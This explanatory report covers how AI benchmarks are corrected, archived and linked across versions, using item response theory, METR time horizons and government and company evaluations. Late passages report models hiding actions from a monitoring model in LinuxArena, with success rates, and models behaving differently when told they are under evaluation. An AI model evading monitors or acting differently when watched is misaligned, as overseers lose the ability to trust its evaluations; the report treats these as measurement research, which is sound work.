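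Now suppose the answer key to question 17 was right but the wording was wrong. The maintainers would have to ask both models the corrected question. If the old model is no longer available, they can leave out question 17 and compare the models on the other 19 questions, where the old model scores 63% and the new one 89%.

According to the FrontierMath changelog, Epoch AI made both kinds of repair in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty marking program, so Epoch AI re-marked the stored solutions, and five model entries gained a mark. Another had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only two solved the corrected problem. Not rerunning the weaker models saved money, though there is a small chance that one of them would have solved it too.

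Re-marking is more complicated when a judge model applies the key. *Judging Against the Reference* tested what judges do when the key conflicts with their knowledge. When the researchers swapped the reference answers, Llama-3.3-70B's marking accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 96.0% to 36.2% in the worst case. A corrected key should cause less trouble than a swapped one because its answers are right. But a judge that learned the same mistake as the question's author may keep marking by the old answer, so people should check its verdicts on the corrected questions.

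Maintainers should therefore correct known errors and publish the old and corrected scores together. They can also keep the faulty questions, unscored, to check for leaked answers, because a model that gives the same peculiar wrong answer as an old key may well have seen the key.

### What a laboratory would need in 2036

Suppose a laboratory wants to repeat a 2026 test in 2036. To test a new model, it needs the items, scaffold and judge, but no old models. To re-mark the answers from 2026, it needs those answers in full. To check an old result from the beginning, or to put new questions to a 2026 model, it needs the model itself.

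| Part | What to save in 2026 | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Items and keys | Every version, with the date and reason for each change | Questions may depend on outdated facts or software |
| Scaffold and tools | Code, exact library versions, a copy of the whole software environment | Old software may not run on new machines, and live websites will have changed |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time, memory and attempts, and the type of machine | Faster machines do more in the same time |
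| Judge | The model file, its hash, instructions and settings | A commercial judge may be gone |
| Results | Full answers, the judge's full replies, failed connections | Private questions may leak from the archive |

Even careful documentation doesn't fix every test condition. FrontierMath's instructions list eight software libraries with exact version numbers, but limit each program to 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025". A laboratory using a typical machine from 2036 would in effect give models a more generous limit.

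Failed connections can look like wrong answers. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems had errors in the connection to xAI's servers. Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong, and the model scored 2%. Without Epoch AI's published note, a reader in 2036 would not know about the connection errors.

Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in their own records. They had pairs of judges debate an answer before deciding, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and they hadn't saved the judges' full replies or noted which were unreadable. They can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate without rerunning the experiment.

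The old models are the hardest part to keep available. Anyone can store an open-weight model, though differences in chips and software may slightly change its answers. A commercial model stays with its developer, so the laboratory would need a contract requiring the developer to keep the model and the software that runs it, or to deposit both with a trusted body such as a government safety institute. Developers have good reasons to hesitate, since storing and running old models costs money and every extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

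A cheaper precaution is to collect more answers from each model before its developer withdraws it. Maintainers could write several hundred reserve questions, run each model on them shortly before withdrawal, and seal both the questions and the answers. When they need a new version of the test in 2030, they can build part of it from the reserve questions, which the old models will already have answered.

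## How accurately can scores be carried from one version to the next?

Maintainers who change a benchmark can continue its record by linking, which means estimating a rule that converts scores on the old version into scores on the new one. In chemistry, one equation was enough to convert HbA1c results, but no single equation worked in every case for oil and grease. Evaluators need results from both versions to find out which of these examples a benchmark resembles.

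### Common questions and common models

Maintainers can link two versions through questions that appear in both, such as reserve questions that old models answered before being withdrawn. Suppose the 2026 and 2030 versions of a test share 40 questions. Model A, which took only the 2026 version, got 20 of them right, and Model B, which took only the 2030 version, got 30. B did better on the same questions. Maintainers can also use the shared questions to judge how hard the others are. If B got 75% of the shared questions right but only 50% of those written for 2030, the new questions are harder, and B's total score understates how well it did compared with A.

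The alternative is to run the same models on both versions. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on the old version and 30, 55 and 80 on the new one. Multiplying the old scores by 1.25 and subtracting 20 gives all three new scores exactly. By this rule, a model that scored 70 before its developer withdrew it would have scored about 67.5 on the new version. But if a fourth model scores 60 on the old version and 45 on the new one, the rule is wrong by 10 points for that model, and it could be just as wrong for the withdrawn one.

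Costa writes this kind of rule as

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is the scale on which the analyst compares scores, such as plain percentages or logarithms. The constant $\alpha$ shifts every model's score by the same amount. The slope $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the gaps between models, so a $\beta$ of 1.25 turns a gap of 20 points into one of 25. The error $\epsilon$ is the part of a particular model's score that the rule doesn't predict. If $\beta$ is 1, the new version is harder or easier by a fixed amount, and trends look the same on both versions.

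### Item response theory

A link between total scores ignores which questions each model got right. Item response theory, the statistical method that MLCommons borrowed from school exams, uses the individual answers. A common version of it gives the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

- $\theta_m$ is the model's ability.
- $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.
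- $a_i$ is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. If the discrimination is 2, the chance is 88%.

When every question has the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty (Stanford CRFM, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, 2025). An evaluator can then estimate ability from the number of right answers alone, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. The drawback is that an ambiguous question, which strong AI models fail about as often as weak ones, counts as much as a good one.

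Ability and difficulty appear in the formula only as a difference. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, so the zero point is arbitrary, and two separate analyses will usually have different zero points. The 40 shared questions serve as anchors to align them. If their average difficulty is 0 in the old analysis and 0.5 in the new one, the analyst subtracts 0.5 from every ability in the new analysis. When discrimination varies between questions, the units can differ too, and the analyst needs to rescale the abilities as well as shift them.

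### What has to stay the same

Scores can be carried accurately from one version to the next only if both versions measure the same construct. Suppose an old test measures how well a model writes short programs, and its replacement measures how well a model manages a large software project. An analyst can fit a line through the scores of models that took both, but the line only describes how the two skills were related in those models. It won't accurately predict the new score of a later model that writes good short programs but manages projects badly.

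Results can differ greatly between constructs. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for its own tasks, which are mostly software, although horizons for mathematics were fairly similar.

Safety tests may be especially hard to link. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and treats safety as several underlying tendencies. Replacing questions about weapons with questions about self-harm might therefore break the link between two versions of a test, even if their length and overall difficulty were the same.

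The protocol has to match too. If the old version ran with one scaffold and the new version with another, the link will include the effect of the scaffold. The anchors also have to cover the range of ability in which people want to convert scores. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which builds a Rasch scale for each category of test, notes that the estimate for a new model is poor when that model falls outside the range of the models used to build the scale. Its remedy is to generate new questions near the new model's limit. Frontier models are outside the old range almost by definition, so this problem will be common.

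### How METR's estimates moved

METR should find it easier than most maintainers to carry scores from one version to the next, because it measures in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures against the logarithm of the time people need for each task. This method resembles item response theory, but uses human time instead of an estimated difficulty.

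In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its measurements with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

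METR gives estimates on both versions for seven leading models:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

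METR points out that the new estimates mostly lie within the old margins of error. Those margins are wide, though, and the changes have a pattern, with estimates falling for the two oldest models and rising for all the others. Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks 54 times as long as the first GPT-4 could on version 1.0, and 91 times as long on version 1.1.

The same pattern appears in the trend. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The two trends are based on slightly different sets of models, but none of those models had become more capable between the two calculations. Some readers nonetheless took the update as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant part of the update.

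METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and only slightly to the new software. That seems right on average, but perhaps not for every model. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and METR found that both GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, the difference almost disappeared.

The revision kept the same unit, but METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. It considered the better test "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

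METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models tested on version 1.0, because some were no longer available and others would have needed a substantially different scaffold. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it combined its old estimates with the new ones. The combined record gives a doubling time since 2019 of 196 days, the same as before. This match is less reassuring than it would be if METR had re-measured those three models, which are at the early end of the trend line.

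### What seven models can show

Costa estimated the link between the two versions from seven models, using the logarithm of the horizon. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Each doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to

$$2^{1.206} \approx 2.3$$

on the new one. The difference compounds. A model that is four doublings ahead of another on the old version is 16 times ahead, but on the new version it is $2^{4 \times 1.206}$, or about 28 times, ahead. At the two ends of the confidence interval the figure would be 17 and 47. So someone who forecast from version 1.0 and checked the forecast against version 1.1 could be badly wrong about the number of hours even if progress had gone exactly as expected.

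The interval only just excludes a slope of 1, and the evidence for a uniform stretch depends largely on two versions of GPT-4. The seven pairs in METR's January table give a slope of about 1.26. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the slope drops to about 1.03, and the other five models gain around 23% on average. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. But the two GPT-4 versions are close together at the bottom of the range, so leaving out one has little effect while the other remains.

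Five models are too few to show whether the stretch applies across the whole range or the new tasks are just harder for models as weak as GPT-4, since the interval around 1.03 runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.5. The difference affects how recent scores are converted. For a model at 200 minutes on version 1.0, the line through all seven models gives about 276 minutes on version 1.1, and the line through the recent five gives about 250.

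Costa's slope may be lower than January's because Costa collected METR's figures in August, after METR had corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis. The correction, reported in March (METR, 2026), lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. It thus changed the scale again without any change to the tasks.

Another weakness, which Costa acknowledges, is that the method treats the old estimates as exact. Random errors in them would make the fitted line too flat. This seems to be a minor problem here, because fitting January's figures from new to old implies a slope of 1.28 instead of 1.26. This check would not detect errors that affect both versions, such as a wrong human time for a task they share.

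The main difficulty is the small number of models. Costa calculates that with seven models, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it were at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models, if they were as noisy and as spread out as these seven. Even the full set of 14 models that METR re-estimated is well short of that. Maintainers could use fewer than 31 if they chose anchor models from the top, middle and bottom of the range, which is much cheaper than running every model.

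### METR's harder tasks of November 2026

By late 2026 METR needed harder tasks again. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in January, but comparing the two figures does not show that models have improved fivefold, because the tasks changed in between. The January revision had itself raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

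The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement, where success is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on METR's coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. If METR had combined both kinds of task in one time horizon, the result would have depended heavily on the proportions. Linking that result to version 1.1 could not have corrected for this, because version 1.1 measured something narrower.

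METR's trend seems more reliable than its individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. The growth rate stays the same if an error multiplies every horizon by the same number, but it would change if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test for one likely source of that second kind of error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Replacing tasks also changed the doubling time more than any of these variations did, since the move to version 1.1 shortened the doubling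 time since 2023 by 21%.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

Costa also tried to link MMLU to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, using six models with scores on both. How accurately scores carried over depended on the scale.

| Scale used for the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit (logarithm of the odds of a right answer) | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar scale based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 |
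| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

The slope relating MMLU-Pro scores to MMLU scores depends on the scale used, even when it is calculated from the same twelve scores. On the logit and probit scales, MMLU-Pro looks like MMLU made harder by a fixed amount. In plain percentages, the gaps between models are nearly a third wider on MMLU-Pro, and on a logarithmic scale they are twice as wide.

The choice of rule makes little difference in the middle of the data and a lot at the edge. A hypothetical model scores 80% on MMLU and 60% on MMLU-Pro, and each rule fits it exactly. For a later model that scores 98% on MMLU, the slope for plain percentages predicts 84% on MMLU-Pro, the logarithmic slope 90%, and the logit slope 95%. If a regulator set a threshold at 90%, the predicted score would be below, at, or above it, depending on the rule.

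The logit and probit scales are more natural for scores that cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but Costa notes that this alone does not make either of them correct. The evidence for a fixed shift is weak in any case, because the interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the data are consistent with a stretch or shrinkage of 15%. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning. Costa therefore treats the exercise as a stress test of linking methods and doesn't offer a formula for converting scores.

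### Epoch AI's common scale

If two tests share few models, an analyst can try to connect them through other tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 38 benchmarks and 179 models, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

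$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. The formula is much the same as the one for single questions, with a whole benchmark in place of each question. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

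The dataset has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and test. GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale without a test in common, because tests shared with the models in between connect them. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gain about 0.55 a year.

Ho and colleagues tested the scale by using it to predict METR's time horizons, which it had not used. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the conversion was

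$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C_m-4.58}$$

For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, between METR's 138 on version 1.0 and 214 on version 1.1. For Claude Opus 4 it gives 43 minutes, half of METR's 86. So the scale works well for ranking models broadly by capability over several years, but not for converting a single model's score. An error of only 0.1 in capability also changes the horizon by almost half.

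Such misses happen partly because a single number cannot describe a model that is much better at some things than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a maintainer retired a coding test and used this scale to link it to a test with images, the conversion would favour one developer's models over another's.

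The data have weaknesses too. Many scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. A new benchmark that nearly every model fails is probably rated too difficult, because the curve is flat at low scores. Ho and colleagues worked with whole benchmarks, so splitting a test into two equal halves and entering both would double its weight without adding information.

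People now use scales of this kind to ask whether AI progress is speeding up. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method only as a prompt for further investigation. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 38% figure applies to Ho and colleagues' method, not to METR's estimate, but it shows how easily noise on a common scale can look like a change of pace.

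Adding another link can take the result further from what people want to know. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons converted from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Conversion error may explain some of this, but a twofold error in a horizon is far too small to explain a 33-fold gap. Most of the gap probably arises because benchmark tasks are well defined and real projects are messy, so the two sets of figures measure different constructs.

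### Keeping the anchors' difficulties fixed

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, offer a method designed for benchmarks that keep growing. Analysts usually refit everything whenever they add questions, which costs more each time and also shifts the abilities already published for old models. Habba and colleagues instead use fixed parameter calibration, a standard method in educational testing. It works like this:

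1. Run a set of reference models on the first batch of questions and estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination.
2. Group similar questions together and choose one from each group as an anchor.
3. When new questions arrive, estimate their difficulty and discrimination while holding those of the anchors at their old values.
4. Choose anchors from the new questions in the same way, and keep those fixed too.
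5. Test a later model on the anchors alone, estimate its ability, and predict its score on everything else.

Their version allows a model to have several abilities, which relaxes the assumption that caused trouble for Epoch's scale. They tried it on two collections of results: 395 models on six benchmarks, and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors from each benchmark, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Adding more benchmarks did not cause the errors to build up.

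With an error of 2 or 3 points, we can still follow a trend over several years, but we can't reliably separate two leading models that are a point apart or tell whether a model at 69% has crossed a limit of 70%.

Simply averaging the scores on 100 random questions ranked the models almost as accurately as the method did. On the six benchmarks, the average's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the full results, compared with 0.94 for the method with 100 anchors. On MMLU both gave 0.98. The statistical model helps most when there are few anchors. The choice of anchors also affects accuracy. When Habba and colleagues used the most discriminating questions instead of a representative spread, the errors were much larger.

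The experiment also left out the hardest part of a real revision, which is that newer models are stronger than the reference models and the old questions have had longer to enter their training data. Habba and colleagues instead added the benchmarks in random order, using results they already had. Maintainers can therefore hope for an accuracy of 2 to 3 points when the anchors still work as they did at the start.

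Carrying scores over also takes many reference models. On the six benchmarks, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable only with about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU. It is easy to collect that many small open models, but a maintainer of a costly test for agents may have results from only ten.

### The government's estimate of an eight-month lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has used item response theory to estimate how far Chinese models are behind American ones. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results in May. It fitted a Rasch model to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five subject areas equally, and controlled the scaffold and token budgets throughout.

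CAISI measures ability on a point scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and roughly eight months behind the frontier.

The margins of error were small, at 28 points either way for both models, but they cover chance variation, not the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model looked similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Changing the benchmarks therefore cut the estimated lag from eight months to about two, far more than the margins of error would suggest. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and two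 of them were not public, but even an honest choice of benchmarks involves deciding which abilities to count.

In July, CAISI used the same method to evaluate another Chinese model (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It kept old tests such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam in the calculation as "historical benchmarks" but no longer listed them among its main results. This is a sensible way to use an ageing test, because older models' scores on it still help to keep the early part of the scale fixed, even though it may provide no information about the newest models.

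CAISI also fitted a separate scale for hacking ability. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model from December on the overall scale and one from February on the hacking scale. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would have underestimated GLM-5.2's hacking ability by using the overall scale.

### When there are too few models

Exam boards test thousands of people on perhaps a hundred questions, whereas AI evaluators tend to have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, many of them closely related. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the results. They simulated answers from realistic question difficulties and model abilities, taken from six well-known benchmarks, so that they knew the true values. They then tried to recover those values with four estimation methods under 18,000 sets of conditions.

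The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle large benchmarks, but gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few models or when the models' abilities fell into clusters instead of a bell curve. AI models' abilities are likely to cluster, because a typical leaderboard has several variants of each developer's latest release.

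CAISI's estimate could still be right. Each model's ability is estimated from its answers to many questions, so 35 models may be enough to place each of them on the scale reasonably well. But there are only 35 answers from which to estimate a question's difficulty, or fewer if some models never took that test. Linking versions through common questions is therefore riskier than ranking models, because the link depends on the difficulty of those particular questions. A maintainer could check the link by leaving out one developer's models, refitting the scale and seeing whether the link moves.

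### Anchors that models have learned

A link assumes that an anchor question is as hard for new models as it was for old models of the same ability. Specialists call a violation of this assumption differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that a question with this problem behaves differently between groups because of something specific to one group, not because of a difference in ability. For example, a leaked question is easier for models that have seen it than for equally able models that haven't.

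To see the effect, return to the 40 questions shared by the 2026 and 2030 versions. Suppose that each has a difficulty of 0 and that model A, with an ability of 0, gets 20 right. Model B has the same ability but has memorised ten of the questions. It gets those ten right and half of the other 30, for a total of 25. An analyst who uses the Rasch model and holds the anchors' difficulties fixed will estimate B's ability as

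$$\theta_B = \ln\frac{25}{15} \approx 0.51$$

On CAISI's scale that is an error of about 89 points, more than the 51 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini.

The error then spreads to questions that have not leaked. Suppose B gets half of the new questions right. Their true difficulty is 0, but the analyst believes B's ability is 0.51 and so estimates their difficulty as 0.51. In 2031, model C, which also has a true ability of 0 and has not seen any of the questions before, takes only the new ones and gets half right. The analyst therefore estimates C's ability as 0.51 too. Dropping the leaked anchors at that stage would not help, because the error is now in the estimated difficulty of the new questions.

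Links through common models can go wrong in the same way. If two versions are equally hard but the anchor models have memorised part of the old one, those models might score 70 on the old version and 60 on the new. The maintainers would conclude that the new version is 10 points harder and add 10 points to every later score before comparing it with the old record, even for models that never saw the old test.

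Analysts can look for bad anchors by fitting the scale, finding questions on which some group of models does better or worse than its ability predicts, and refitting without them. Zheng and Yang used three rounds of this process to find questions that were equally hard for models of the same ability from different developers, but they were checking rankings, not linking versions. In the example, B's perfect score on ten questions would stand out against its 50% on the other 30.

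*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes that a conversion fitted to all the anchors together needs them to stay stable only as a group. If some become a little harder and others a little easier, the changes cancel, but leaks all make questions easier, so their effects don't cancel.

Cleaning also fails if most of the anchors have leaked. If B had memorised 30 of the 40 questions, the other ten would look like the exceptions, and an automatic procedure might remove them. If exposure had made every anchor slightly easier, none would stand out and the whole effect would look like an increase in ability. Statistics alone cannot distinguish easier questions from greater ability, since the formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty.

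Maintainers therefore need some anchors that models are unlikely to have seen. If they have sealed half of the test, they can estimate the link separately from each half. Suppose the models of 2030 are estimated at 1.5 from the public anchors and 1.0 from the sealed ones. The maintainers should use the sealed anchors to set the difficulty of the new questions before they release the new version, because every later score will depend on that difficulty.

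## Do safety decisions need a long record or a current test?

A government that wants to know whether AI models are getting safer needs scores that go back several years. A company deciding whether to release a model next week needs to know what that model can do, and can manage without the history. People use safety scores for four main purposes, and a different kind of test suits each:

- Tracking a trend needs a linked record. No single test can measure both weak and strong models for long, so evaluators have to join several together.
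- Checking that a new model is no worse than the last needs a test that is the same for both models. Evaluators can revise it between releases if they rerun the older model.
- Ruling out a dangerous capability needs a current test, hard enough that models without the capability fail it. Once harmless models pass, evaluators should retire it for this purpose.
- Proving compliance needs a named and frozen version, with a date on which the rule moves to a newer one, so that developers know in advance what counts as a pass.

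### Following a trend and checking the next model

Anthropic tracks its models' general ability with the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's common scale. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with and without safeguards) puts Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, at 159.5. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, so the scale can't reliably separate the two. The scale is more useful for spotting a change in a trend over several years. Anthropic concluded from it that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had raised the trend line once without making later progress faster.

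Anthropic recalculates the whole AECI scale whenever it publishes an update, so old values move slightly. This hardly affects trends, because every point on a chart comes from the same calculation. But a promise to stop at an AECI of 165 would mean something slightly different after each update.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall average could have hidden both changes. Since the comparison needs only recent models, which are still available to run, the developer can revise a test and rerun it on all of them. Anthropic did this with a test in which an automated attacker tries to get past a model's safeguards. It removed two broken tasks, added seven and upgraded the model that checks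 for cheating, then reran the test on four models.

Short fixed tests can also show whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tried this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, then giving each model 40 questions and comparing its estimated ability with an earlier estimate. This check caught 84% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every question. A model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

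Sometimes a safety score depends on a safeguard that the developer keeps improving. In LinuxArena, a model tries to hide its actions from a monitoring model. Anthropic reports that, against the monitor it now uses, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts with its written reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings, but against an older, weaker monitor. Evaluators should keep the monitor fixed to find out whether models are getting stealthier, and use the current monitor to find out how exposed the company is today.

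### Ruling out a dangerous capability

A test can rule out a danger only if a dangerous model would almost certainly pass it and a harmless one would usually fail. If $D$ means that the model has the dangerous capability, the chance that it does after failing the test is

$$P(D\mid\text{fail})=\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(\text{fail}\mid D)\,P(D)+P(\text{fail}\mid\text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}$$

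Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would fail the test 5% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.6%.

Two years later, harmless models have become good enough to pass the same test 90% of the time. When a new model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 10% to 10.5%. The result gives evaluators almost no information, even though nobody has changed the test and no model has memorised it.

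Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had set benchmark scores below which it could easily conclude that a model couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, but Anthropic still concluded that it couldn't do the job, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey was a poor substitute. Employees had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic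 contacted them to clarify. After that, 15 of the 16 answers were "Unlikely", and one employee had never directly answered the question.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own test results and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. Evidence from public use is available only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

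By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had dropped or was about to drop several more tests:

| Test | Reason for dropping it | What Anthropic uses now |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | Saturated | ExploitGym (turning known flaws into working attacks) |
| Automated AI research tasks | Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them | Daily use by staff, the AECI, measures of research speed, and CoBench, a test based on real engineering problems |
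| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | A passing design might not work biologically | No direct replacement named; other biology tests and expert trials continue |

Anthropic dropped the DNA test because it was a poor measure, not because models had reached the maximum score. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, but the grading could reject some valid designs, so a low score was weak evidence of safety.

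ExploitGym is a harder test than CyberGym, but it measures a different skill, so the two don't form a continuous record. After a successful attack on one of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, a judge model checks whether the attacker used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs the judge was always the model under test, so it changed with every model. This makes the scores hard to compare unless one fixed judge re-marks the saved attempts.

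OpenAI has also been adding new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model must predict the results of biology experiments that researchers have not yet shared publicly. The company collected 21 such results from seven academics. No model can have read the answers in a published paper, but this advantage ends when the academics publish. This kind of test is therefore better suited to a decision about a current model than to building a long record, and with only 21 results, even that decision would need other evidence.

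### When a company's promise names a test

Suppose a company promises to restrict any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. The test's maintainers then repair tasks that had been rejecting correct solutions, and run three older models on the old and new versions.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 58% |
| C | 60% | 70% |

For these models, a score of 50% on version 1 corresponds to 58% on version 2. If the company applies its 50% limit to version 2, it will restrict models that would have scored only about 43% on version 1. If the revision had made the test harder, the same mistake would have loosened the limit.

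Moving the limit to 58% is better, but if the conversion is typically off by 3 points, a new model that scores 56% could be above or below the original limit. The company could also run that model on version 1, provided version 1 hasn't leaked. Otherwise, the cautious choice for a dangerous capability is to set the new limit at 55%. For a minimum refusal rate, the cautious choice is to raise the limit instead, because a higher refusal rate is reassuring.

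A conversion also can't show whether 50% was a sensible limit. If the company chose it because an experiment showed that models at that level gave real help to inexperienced attackers, it could repeat the experiment and see what score on version 2 corresponds to the same amount of help. This would cost more than running three old models, but it would connect the limit to the harm the company wants to prevent.

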